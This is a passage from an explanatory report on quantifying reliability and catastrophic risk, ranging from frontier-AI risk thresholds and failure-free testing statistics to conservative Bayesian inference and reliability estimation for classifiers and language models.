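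Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions in force in 2025, had a similar structure. One threshold was the ability to give significant help with such weapons to people with a basic technical background. In May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. "Could not rule out" describes the state of the evidence and is consistent with either a 5% or a 60% chance that the model had the capability.

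The probability of harm also depends on factors other than a model's capability, such as how many people attempt the harm and how well safeguards work. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to cause a certain catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding alone and a 1 in 1 million chance with a model's help. The model's help raises the expected number of catastrophes from 0.0001 to 0.001 a year. If only 10 people try, the number rises from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the added risk differs a hundredfold. If safeguards deny the model's help to 90% of the 1,000 people, the expected number rises only to 0.00019.

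Thresholds are popular because developers can test a model's capabilities before release but cannot test how many people will attempt an attack. Developers can use these tests only to determine when they need safeguards, and must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Developers usually express that judgement in words. In a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, Anthropic described the risk as "very low, but not completely negligible". One reader could take this to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million. Safety integrity levels also sort risk into a few categories, but each level has numerical limits, so an engineer can check whether a system belongs in it.

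The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes slightly closer to setting a number. Companies that sign it must choose their own measurable tiers of risk and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also include estimates of risk.

### Should there be numerical limits on catastrophic risk?

Some researchers want the limits to refer to harm directly. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits on how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a given amount of damage. Companies could work back from such a limit to the capabilities and safeguards they can test, much as engineers derive a requirement for a car's detector from the tolerable frequency.

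The usual objection is that the estimates would be falsely precise. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by language models, so an estimate would multiply several guesses. If each of four guesses could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 81 times too high or too low. A developer that wanted to release its model could choose a favourable value for each guess and present the result as a calculation.

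Supporters of numerical limits can reply that a company that releases a model accepts whatever risk it believes the model carries, even if it never states a number. If its staff think the chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000, calling the risk "very low" makes it harder for outsiders to object. Aviation's figure of one in a billion rests partly on an arbitrary assumption, but regulators could publish it and engineers could divide it among components.

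This reply is convincing about setting a limit, but less convincing about estimating the risk. Society can decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe is too high without knowing how to measure the chance for a particular model. Koessler and colleagues accept that the risk is hard to estimate, and recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They also think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limits, since a company that sets its own can choose one it expects to meet.

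Even a rough estimate can sometimes show whether a model meets a risk limit, if the developer reports it as a range. Suppose independent assessors put a model's annual risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The model would meet a limit of 1 in 100 and exceed a limit of 1 in a million. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the assessors could not tell whether the model met it, and the regulator would need a rule for who bears the burden of proof.

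## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Once someone has set a maximum failure rate, engineers need evidence that the system stays within it. The most direct evidence is a long test on realistic demands with no failures. The required length of the test depends on the maximum failure rate and on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the engineers will accept.

### Counting demands without a failure

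Suppose a system must fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. If it fails at exactly that rate, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure, so a clean run of 1,000 is weak evidence. Its chance of getting through 3,000 is only 5%, and a worse system's chance is lower still. If engineers require 3,000 demands without a failure, a system that breaks the limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing, which statisticians call 95% confidence.

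To claim with confidence C that the failure probability is at most p, engineers need n failure-free demands, where

(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is about 3/p for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many demands.

| Highest failure probability claimed | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
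|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Ladkin and Littlewood show that the same multiples apply to hours of continuous operation. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per million hours takes 3 million hours of operation without a failure.

Some requirements in earlier sections are much easier to test by this standard than others. The relief valve that may fail on 1 in 150 demands needs about 450 demands without a failure. The pedestrian detector that may fail on 1 in a million needs 3 million encounters with a pedestrian in the car's path, which would take 300,000 hours of driving at 10 encounters an hour.

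When systems are tested at a 95% confidence level, more than 5% of those that pass may still fail too often. Suppose engineers test 100 systems, of which 90 fail slightly more often than the limit of 1 in 1,000 and 10 almost never fail. About 4 or 5 of the bad systems will pass by luck, along with all 10 good ones, so nearly a third of the systems that pass will exceed the limit.

A system can also fail the test even though it meets the limit. One that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 demands. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need a failure probability of about 1 in 28,000. Engineers can make a good system more likely to pass by deciding in advance to allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 demands instead of 3,000.

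### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that the demands are independent, that they come from the system's real use, and that the testers notice every failure. If any of these assumptions is false, a test with no failures can be much weaker evidence of reliability.

Suppose a tester films 300 street scenes and takes 10 nearly identical images from each. The 3,000 images may contain little more information than 300 would, and 300 images support a failure rate limit of only 1 in 100.

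Gaps in the test can matter even more. If the test leaves out a kind of demand that makes up 1% of real use, the system could fail on every demand of that kind. Its failure probability could then be 1 in 100, however many other demands it had handled without failing. Even a small difference between past and future demands can matter. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of programs with a maintenance mode, which engineers enter with a special combination of inputs and in which the program stops doing its normal job. Records of normal use will not contain that combination, so a program with no recorded failures will still fail whenever the combination occurs by chance in a new application.

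If testers notice only half of all failures, they need 6,000 demands with no observed failure to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. When another language model checks the answers, the number of demands needed therefore depends on the share of wrong answers that model misses.

Ladkin and Littlewood add that the failure probability must stay constant and that one demand must not affect the next. Programs with memory can sometimes satisfy this if the tester defines a demand broadly enough. For example, a program that detects rapid rises in temperature must store several readings, but if it resets afterwards, the whole series can count as one demand.

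The hardest condition to check is that nothing unrecorded affects the results. In one case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe, a developer told assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A long record of operation in places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

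### Testing for one failure in a billion

The flight-control computer that Butler and Finelli consider, with its limit of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
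| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli say these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than 10 copies. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the computer meets its target, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

Testing faster than real time helps if the system handles few inputs in normal use. Let K be the number of inputs per hour, t the length of the mission in hours, P the permitted probability of failure and R the time needed to test one input. The expected test time before the first failure is approximately

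R × K × t / P

Butler and Finelli keep the target failure probability at one in a billion over 10 hours and assume that each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They warn that the lower rows are optimistic, because a system that handles few inputs usually takes longer over each one and the testers also have to check every answer.

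The AI systems that most resemble this case make infrequent decisions, take a fraction of a second over each one and produce answers that software can check. An example is a model that draws up a factory's production schedule once a night, if another program can verify that the schedule breaks no rules. A car's perception software does not qualify, because it processes many images a second. An AI agent whose tasks each take an hour does not qualify either, because each test would also take an hour.

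A classifier that inspects a dam for cracks once a month can process a stored photograph almost instantly, but preparing the test would take much longer than running it. The 16 days in the table correspond to about 14 million inputs. If a person took 30 seconds to label each photograph, labeling them all would take about 116,000 hours. The operator would also need 14 million photographs that represented the dam's real conditions.

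### What a clean record implies about the future

The calculation so far gives confidence in a limit on the failure rate. Users may prefer to know how likely the system is to run for the next month without failing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates this probability using Bayesian statistics, in which an initial belief about the failure rate is updated as evidence arrives.

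They assume that the failure rate is constant but unknown, and describe the initial belief, called the prior, with two numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, the observer starts out as if they had already seen a failures in b hours. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An observer with no useful prior knowledge is difficult to represent mathematically. Littlewood and Strigini choose a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, which simplifies the formula to

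t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. Its chance of surviving another 10,000 hours is 9%. To be 95% sure that it will survive the next 1,000 hours, an observer would need to have seen 19,000 failure-free hours.

The result depends on the prior, and an observer with good reason to trust the system can start from a more favourable one. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who wants to believe, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at 45.8% before the test. A short test adds little confidence that a system is very reliable, because a much less reliable one would probably have passed as well.

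### Why debugging brings diminishing returns

When a program fails during testing, developers usually fix the fault and continue testing. A reliability growth model uses the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become and to predict further improvement.

Such models can work well for modest targets, but each improvement takes longer than the last. In Littlewood and Strigini's table for the command and control system mentioned earlier, each extra second of mean time to failure took 66 seconds of testing between the 40th and 70th failures, and 116 seconds between the 100th and 130th. If this trend continued, a tenfold increase in the mean time to failure would take roughly 80 times as much testing.

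Butler and Finelli extrapolate a growth model to their one in a billion target. In the experiment that supplied their data, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. According to the model, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. At 10 inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the equivalent time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the model remains accurate far beyond the data.

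Growth models also average over good and bad fixes, but the safety of the finished program may depend on whether the last fix introduced a new fault. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a safety-critical program as new after each fix and counting only the failure-free demands since that fix. A program that passes 2,900 demands and fails on the next one needs another 3,000 without failure after the repair.

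### Why other evidence does not close the gap

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone. They may also know that the developer followed a strict process, or have a mathematical proof that the program has certain properties. Littlewood and Strigini examine whether such evidence could justify the strong prior belief that testing cannot justify.

Suppose a development process has produced n systems and all of them met an extremely strict reliability target. With no other knowledge, the probability that the next system will also meet it is

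(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If ten out of ten earlier systems met the target, the estimated probability that a new one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones and that someone has established that all ten met the target. Establishing this for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour would take an enormous number of operating hours.

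A proof can give stronger assurance than testing, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. That description may be wrong, as it was for the Airbus that could not engage reverse thrust on a wet runway. The proof may also contain a mistake. A flawed proof gives no information about how often the program fails, so even a small doubt about the proof can prevent engineers from showing that the program meets a very strict target.

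Combining the process record with failure-free operation helps less than one might hope. Suppose the process record justifies 92% confidence that a system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹ an hour, and 8% that it is 10⁻⁵. The system then runs for 10,000 hours without failing. A system with the worse rate would also run that long without failing about 90% of the time, so confidence in the better rate rises by less than one percentage point. The expected failure rate is still about 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, about 730 times the target of 10⁻⁹.

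In other branches of engineering, a harder test can show that a product will cope with easier conditions. For example, a beam that holds 20 tonnes in a test will hold 10 tonnes in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that software has no comparable measure of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much load. Software that passes a test that seems harder may therefore still fail one that seems easier.

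They advise designing systems so that no complex program needs such extreme reliability. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate protections.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The formula with a and b requires an assessor to state how likely they think every possible failure rate is. Few experts can do this, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on details they have more or less guessed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that these extra assumptions can make the reasoning dangerously unsound.

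In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of their prior belief that they can defend, such as "I am 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000". Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through this example. Before any testing, the worst case consistent with the assessor's statement is a 99% chance that the system fails on exactly 1 in 2,000 demands and a 1% chance that it always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

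0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

Nearly all of this figure comes from the 1% of doubt. To claim 1 in 1,000 on prior belief alone, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the true figure was below 1 in 10,000.

A short test changes the result considerably. 50 demands without a failure rule out a system that always fails. The worst remaining possibility is that the system fails on about 1 in 50 demands, a rate high enough to matter but low enough that it had a 36% chance of passing the test. The assessor's doubt falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand falls to 0.000573.

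This claim still depends mostly on the prior. On their own, 50 clean demands show with 95% confidence only that the probability of failure per demand is below about 6%. If the assessor had started with 90% confidence instead of 99%, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.0013, more than twice the one claimed. An earlier test with about 9,200 clean demands would justify starting with 99%, but a general feeling that the developers are competent would not.

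More testing brings the worst-case failure probability closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the assessor has not said how likely lower values are. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by having the assessor also give a probability that the program has no faults. Even if that probability starts small, it grows with each demand the program handles without failure, and the worst-case failure probability can then fall towards zero. They think an expert could reasonably believe that a very simple program with a formal proof may have no faults.

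The prior that gives the worst case for the next demand does not necessarily give the worst case for the next 10,000, so an assessor cannot find the worst-case probability of 10,000 demands without failure by raising (1 − 0.000573) to the power of 10,000. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities for a future run without failures.

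### Recent uses on self-driving cars

Researchers first developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software, where testers would not tolerate any failure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended it to road tests in which some failures occur. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that, with fairly high prior confidence, the method could reduce the testing a self-driving car needs to a feasible amount. This reduction is justified only if the prior confidence is justified. A later section covers the number of miles.

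Two papers from August 2026 apply the method to cases where cars change or their records are poor. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves to a new operating domain. In its numerical example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain count as about 120 in the new one, even though only 9% of scenarios in the new domain are adverse, compared with 14% in the old one.

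In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply the method to classifiers, including a monitor that decides whether to override a car's planned path. Such a monitor can fail by overriding a safe path or by allowing a dangerous one. Many logs record that a failure occurred but not which kind. Salako and Muhammad find that claims based on these logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

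It is difficult to record which kind of failure occurred. If the monitor allows a path and a collision follows, the mistake is obvious, but if it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. The assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation, and the result depends on how the simulation models other road users. Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not include this uncertainty. They also treat successive decisions as independent, which they accept is at best approximately true, although they check how much the assumption affects their results.

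### Are software failure statistics meaningful?

Daniels and Tudor argue that most of these calculations should not be done, because a program's chance of success changes with its memory and surroundings. They also object to testing many copies at once. Running a million copies for an hour each provides a million hours of data, but no evidence about the second hour. This objection applies to Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies if a fault appears only after a long run, for example because the program slowly uses up its memory.

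They also point to the safety record of aviation, which does not assign failure rates to software. They report that in nearly 30 years, nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that followed the aviation guidelines but implemented its requirements incorrectly. That is impressive evidence for the process, but it excludes cases in which the requirements were wrong. The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, did what its requirements specified. The record also took many years of flying to accumulate, so it is weaker evidence about a new type of system.

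Littlewood and Strigini returned to the dispute in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Some people had used their 1993 paper to defend the aviation approach, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagree. They think it is useful for a calculation to show that there is little reason for confidence in a system, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it.

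They also deny having set a universal limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the reliability engineers can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can afford. By 2011, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was correct.

The practical case for quantifying reliability is strongest when targets are modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test system that ran 320 cases a second on one processor core. At that speed, it would take about four hours to run the 4.61 million cases needed to support a failure rate below 1 in a million with 99% confidence. Some control programs have so few possible inputs that engineers could test every input within a day.

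Ashmore also shows how leaving software out of a calculation can mislead engineers. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and B with probability 10⁻². If engineers assume that A almost never fails, C appears to cause nearly all the risk, so they work on improving C. But if A fails with probability 10⁻², then A and B fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming independence, and cause ten times as much risk as C. Engineers could see this from an estimate of A's failure probability that is right to within a factor of ten.

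The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station originally had a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the operators re-examined the whole plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. The regulators accepted that figure based on the software's development process and analysis of its code. Representative tests supported the figure with high confidence only after the regulators had licensed the reactor.

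Each side is right about different kinds of program. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may be valid for a simple safety lock with no memory, and Ashmore accepts that the statistics will not suit every program. For software that runs continuously, Ashmore's four hours of testing would become 4.61 million hours.

### What changes for learned components

The formulas treat a system as a black box, so they apply to a neural network as well as to conventional code. A classifier with fixed weights that handles each image separately satisfies the condition about memory better than an operating system does. The randomness in a language model's answers doesn't invalidate the calculation either, provided each task starts afresh. But it does undermine exhaustive testing, because a model that handles an input correctly once may fail on the same input the next time.

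Checking the answers is usually harder. Ashmore's test system compared each output with a formal specification that a computer could run, but most learned components have no such specification. If people supply the reference answers and get 1 in 1,000 wrong, a perfect component will appear to fail about three times in 3,000 demands, and will have only a 5% chance of passing a test of that length that allows no failures. Testers would therefore have to recheck every apparent failure.

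Repairing a neural network also casts doubt on more of the existing test evidence than repairing conventional software does. A programmer who corrects one line of conventional code can sometimes show that the change affects only part of the program. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on any input, so there is a stronger reason to restart the test count from zero. If a provider updates a model six times a year and a person needs three minutes to check each answer, repeating a 3,000-demand test for every version takes 900 hours of work a year.

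Developers can also easily produce many versions and keep the one that does best. Suppose they test 20 versions that each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, using 3,000 new demands for each. The chance that at least one version gets through its test without a failure, by luck, is 64%. The version they keep then needs another test on demands that were not used to choose it.

Conservative Bayesian inference can support very low failure probabilities if the assessor believes that the program may be perfect. That belief is hard to defend for a large neural network, because developers expect even a correctly built network to make some errors and have no complete specification to prove it against. Without that belief, an assessor who is 99% confident that a detector misses at most 1 in 2,000 pedestrians cannot use the method to claim 1 in a million, however long the detector goes without a failure. The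 assessor would first have to estimate the probability that the true figure is below 1 in a million, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating such extremes.

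## How is reliability estimated for classifiers and language models?

The tests in the previous section measure only whether the system handled each demand correctly. Some methods for classifiers and language models also use other information, such as how the model behaves on slightly altered inputs or how often users set each kind of task. These methods can give a more relevant estimate from the same test data, but they require more assumptions.

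### Dividing a classifier's inputs into cells

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels the next input it receives in use. If every wrong label counts as a failure, this is the classifier's probability of failure on demand.

Their method relies on an observation about image datasets: images with different correct labels are always at least a certain distance apart. A small enough region around a labelled image should therefore contain only images with the same correct label. Testers can alter the image slightly, thousands of times, without asking anyone to label the new versions. The method has four steps:

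1. Divide all possible inputs into cells small enough to contain only one correct label each.
2. Estimate the probability wᵢ that the next input falls in cell i, by placing a smooth hump over each recorded input and adding up the humps.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and estimate the share qᵢ that the classifier mislabels.
4. Calculate the overall probability of misclassification, Σ wᵢ × qᵢ.

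The third step measures a kind of robustness, but it has to compare the classifier's answers with the correct label. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is useless, even though it is perfectly robust because no alteration changes its answer.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier mislabelled 0.30% of inputs when they weighted every cell equally, and 0.49% when they weighted each cell by how often inputs occurred there in use. The second figure was higher because most errors occurred near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs were also most common.

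On ordinary test points, however, the classifier's error was 1.8%, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust. But they also assume that their data reflect real use, in which case the test error estimates the same probability and the two figures should roughly agree. A likely cause is that, in cells with no labelled data, the method takes the classifier's own most common answer as correct, so a classifier that is wrong throughout such a cell gets a perfect score there.

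The paper's upper confidence bound, 0.4899%, is barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. If the variance the paper lists is right, its own formula gives a bound of about 0.9%.

### Applying the method to images

The space of possible images has too many cells to test each one. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and merely splitting each value's range in half would produce about 10²³⁶ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile in this smaller space and convert the results back into images. They then test a random sample of the regions around those images.

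Within a region, mislabelled images can be extremely rare. Multilevel splitting estimates how rare by breaking an unlikely event into a series of likelier steps, each bringing the image closer to being mislabelled. If 1 in 10 samples passes each of six steps, the overall probability is one in a million. A thousand samples per step can estimate this, whereas 6,000 ordinary samples would have a 99.4% chance of containing no failures. For one handwritten digit, the estimated probability of misclassification was about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹.

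Dong and colleagues applied the method to classifiers for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained two versions of each classifier, one normally and one on images altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training).

| Classifier | Training | Error on test images | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Normal | 2.4% | 0.05% |
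| Digits | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| Photographs | Normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For photographs, the ordinary test error and the method's estimate rank the classifiers differently. Which measure to use depends on the inputs the classifier will receive. The method assumes that every altered image within a region is equally likely, and most of these images have random noise in every pixel. If the camera produces clean pictures, the test error is the better guide, and by that measure the normally trained classifier is better. For digits, the estimates are about 50 and 120 times lower than the test errors. The reconstructed images are smoother than the originals and may be easier to classify.

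### The underwater and ground vehicles

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipelines. Its detector looks for six kinds of object in a water tank, and mislabelling one could bring the vehicle too close to it. The method compresses each image from 196,608 values to 8. The second vehicle is a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs.

Adversarial training reduced the underwater detector's estimated probability of misclassification, but also lowered its average precision (a score that combines precision and recall) on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. The drop was larger for the ground vehicle, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. Dong and colleagues warn that a drop this large can make a detector less reliable even if it becomes more robust.

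They did not compare either vehicle with a numerical safety target. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest basing a target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but note that there is little data on how often people make mistakes in this work.

The method was easier to check on a tool that uses 11 inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples.

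Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method has problems with images. It needs a good estimate of the operational profile from sparse data, correct labels for regions that nobody has labelled, and a realistic description of how inputs vary within each region. Training datasets are often a poor guide to the profile because developers collect similar numbers of examples of each category, however common the categories are in use. Developers can correct this with recordings from real operation, which need no labels for this purpose. For images, the confidence bound also does not account for errors in the estimated profile or in the estimate for each region, so it is too narrow if either is poor.

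Engineers can replace the method's estimators as better ones appear. One of the researchers, Xingyu Zhao, later worked on HIP-LLM, a method for language models by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. HIP-LLM keeps the weighting by use but drops the cells, so nobody has to divide up the space of possible texts. It also gives a range instead of a single estimate.

### Adding error bars to a benchmark score

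A simpler improvement for language models is to calculate how far a benchmark score could be from the model's true average. Miller's 2024 report for Anthropic, *Adding error bars to evals*, does this by treating the benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

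√(s × (1 − s) / n)

and the true average lies within about 1.96 standard errors of the score with 95% confidence. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly therefore has a true average of roughly 88.1% to 91.9%.

Questions are often related, for example when several are about the same passage. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for related questions providing partly the same evidence. If the 1,000 questions come in groups of 10 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error almost doubles and the range widens to between 86.4% and 93.6%.

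Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 88% on the same 1,000 questions. Treating these as separate tests gives the 2-point difference a margin of error of 2.7 points, so it could be due to chance. But if A alone is right on 40 questions and B alone on 20, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to 1.5 points, and A is probably better. This comparison is more precise because questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't add noise.

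These formulas work poorly when failures are very rare. If a model answers all 3,000 questions correctly, its calculated standard error is zero, which would imply that it never fails. The formula for failure-free tests correctly gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000.

### Sharing evidence between related tasks

Reliability is also hard to estimate when a benchmark contains only a few examples of some tasks. HiBayES, a statistical method that Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this by grouping tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. It then uses partial pooling, in which results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, more strongly where data are scarce.

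HIP-LLM shares evidence in the same way. Suppose a model has succeeded on C of N tasks in a subdomain. Let μ be its average success rate across the domain, and ν the number of extra observations that this average is worth. If μ and ν are known, the estimated success rate for the subdomain is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

If the domain average is 70% and counts as 30 observations, a model that succeeds on 9 of 10 Python tasks gets an estimate of (9 + 21) / 40, or 75%. With 900 successes in 1,000 tasks, the estimate is 89%, because the model's own results outweigh the average.

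Pooling helps only if the subdomains are similar. A model that is good at common programming languages may be very bad at a rare one, and if there are few results for the rare language, pooling would make the estimate of its reliability there too high. HIP-LLM shares no evidence between domains, on the reasoning that domains such as coding and law require different skills.

### Using a set of priors

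The values of μ and ν are unknown, so a Bayesian method needs a prior belief about them. HiBayES uses a single prior that favours no particular answer. HIP-LLM lets the assessor give ranges for the prior's parameters and reports the lowest and highest results across those ranges.

The prior has less effect on the estimate as the number of tested tasks grows. Suppose a model succeeds on 8 of 10 tasks, and the assessor's prior is equivalent to having already seen between 1 and 3 successes and between 1 and 3 failures. The estimated success rate then ranges from 9/14 to 11/14, or 64% to 79%. If the model instead succeeds on 800 of 1,000 tasks, the range is only 79.8% to 80.0%.

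Experts may find a range easier to defend than an exact prior, but they can still express it badly. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor believes that a model's average success rate in a domain is between 80% and 90%. The paper turns this into a range of 8 to 18 for a parameter a and 2 to 4 for a parameter b, where the expected rate is a / (a + b). Because a and b vary separately, the set also includes a = 8 with b = 4, which gives an expected rate of 67%, a value the assessor had ruled out.

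### From a success rate to a run of future tasks

HIP-LLM next weights each subdomain by its share of use. If pⱼ is the success rate in subdomain j and wⱼ is that subdomain's share of all tasks, the probability of completing n future tasks without failure is

(Σ wⱼ × pⱼ)ⁿ

The paper's results for two reading tests show how much the weights can matter. One test, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about short passages. The other, RACE-H, has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, scored 90.9% on the first and 55.2% on the second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Consider one user whose tasks are 90% like BoolQ and 10% like RACE-H, and another with the opposite mix. Treating the scores as exact gives these figures:

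| Model and user | Success on one task | Ten tasks without failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mostly yes-or-no questions | 87.3% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, mostly exam questions | 58.8% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly yes-or-no questions | 89.4% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly exam questions | 84.6% | 19% |

The first user would notice only a small difference between the models, but for the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is almost 40 times as likely to complete ten tasks.

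When the success rate is uncertain, an assessor should average the chance of completing all n tasks over the possible success rates, rather than raise the best estimate of the rate to the power n. Suppose a model's success rate is equally likely to be 90% or 99%. Its chance of completing 50 tasks is 0.5% in the first case and 60.5% in the second, for an average of about 31%. Raising the average success rate, 94.5%, to the power 50 gives only about 6%. HIP-LLM therefore uses the whole distribution of possible success rates, and repeats the calculation for each prior to get an upper and a lower bound.

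| | Miller | HiBayES | HIP-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it treats use | Assumes the benchmark represents it | Assumes the benchmark represents it | Weights each kind of task |
| Related tasks | Widens the error bars | Shares evidence | Shares evidence |
| Prior belief | None | One prior | A set of priors |
| Result | A range for the failure probability | A distribution for the failure probability | Bounds on completing n future tasks |

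### What the experiments found

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models on two coding benchmarks and the two reading tests. They had no real usage data, so they weighted each benchmark by its number of questions, which made reading 85% of the total. They report that every model had a success rate of about 80% to 87% on the next task, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and GPT-4o second.

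That ranking does not match the paper's accuracy figures. Weighted as the paper states, those figures give GPT-4o a success rate of about 68%, the lowest of the four, and the other three rates between 80% and 81%. A prior could not plausibly explain such a large gap with this much test data.

A second experiment used simulated data with a known success rate of 58.6% to compare HIP-LLM with HiBayES and two simpler Bayesian methods. With 1,900 simulated tasks, the choice of prior and the usage weights both affected the estimates. With 19,000 tasks, every method came within about one percentage point of the true rate. Some of the figures for HIP-LLM in the larger test must be wrong, because two of the three ranges of median estimates lie partly or wholly outside the 90% intervals that should contain them.

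The experiments therefore do not show that HIP-LLM is more accurate than simpler methods when data are plentiful. A developer with thousands of results could get much of the benefit by averaging the success rates for each kind of task, weighted by its share of use. HIP-LLM is more useful when some tasks have few results, or when assessors disagree about the prior.

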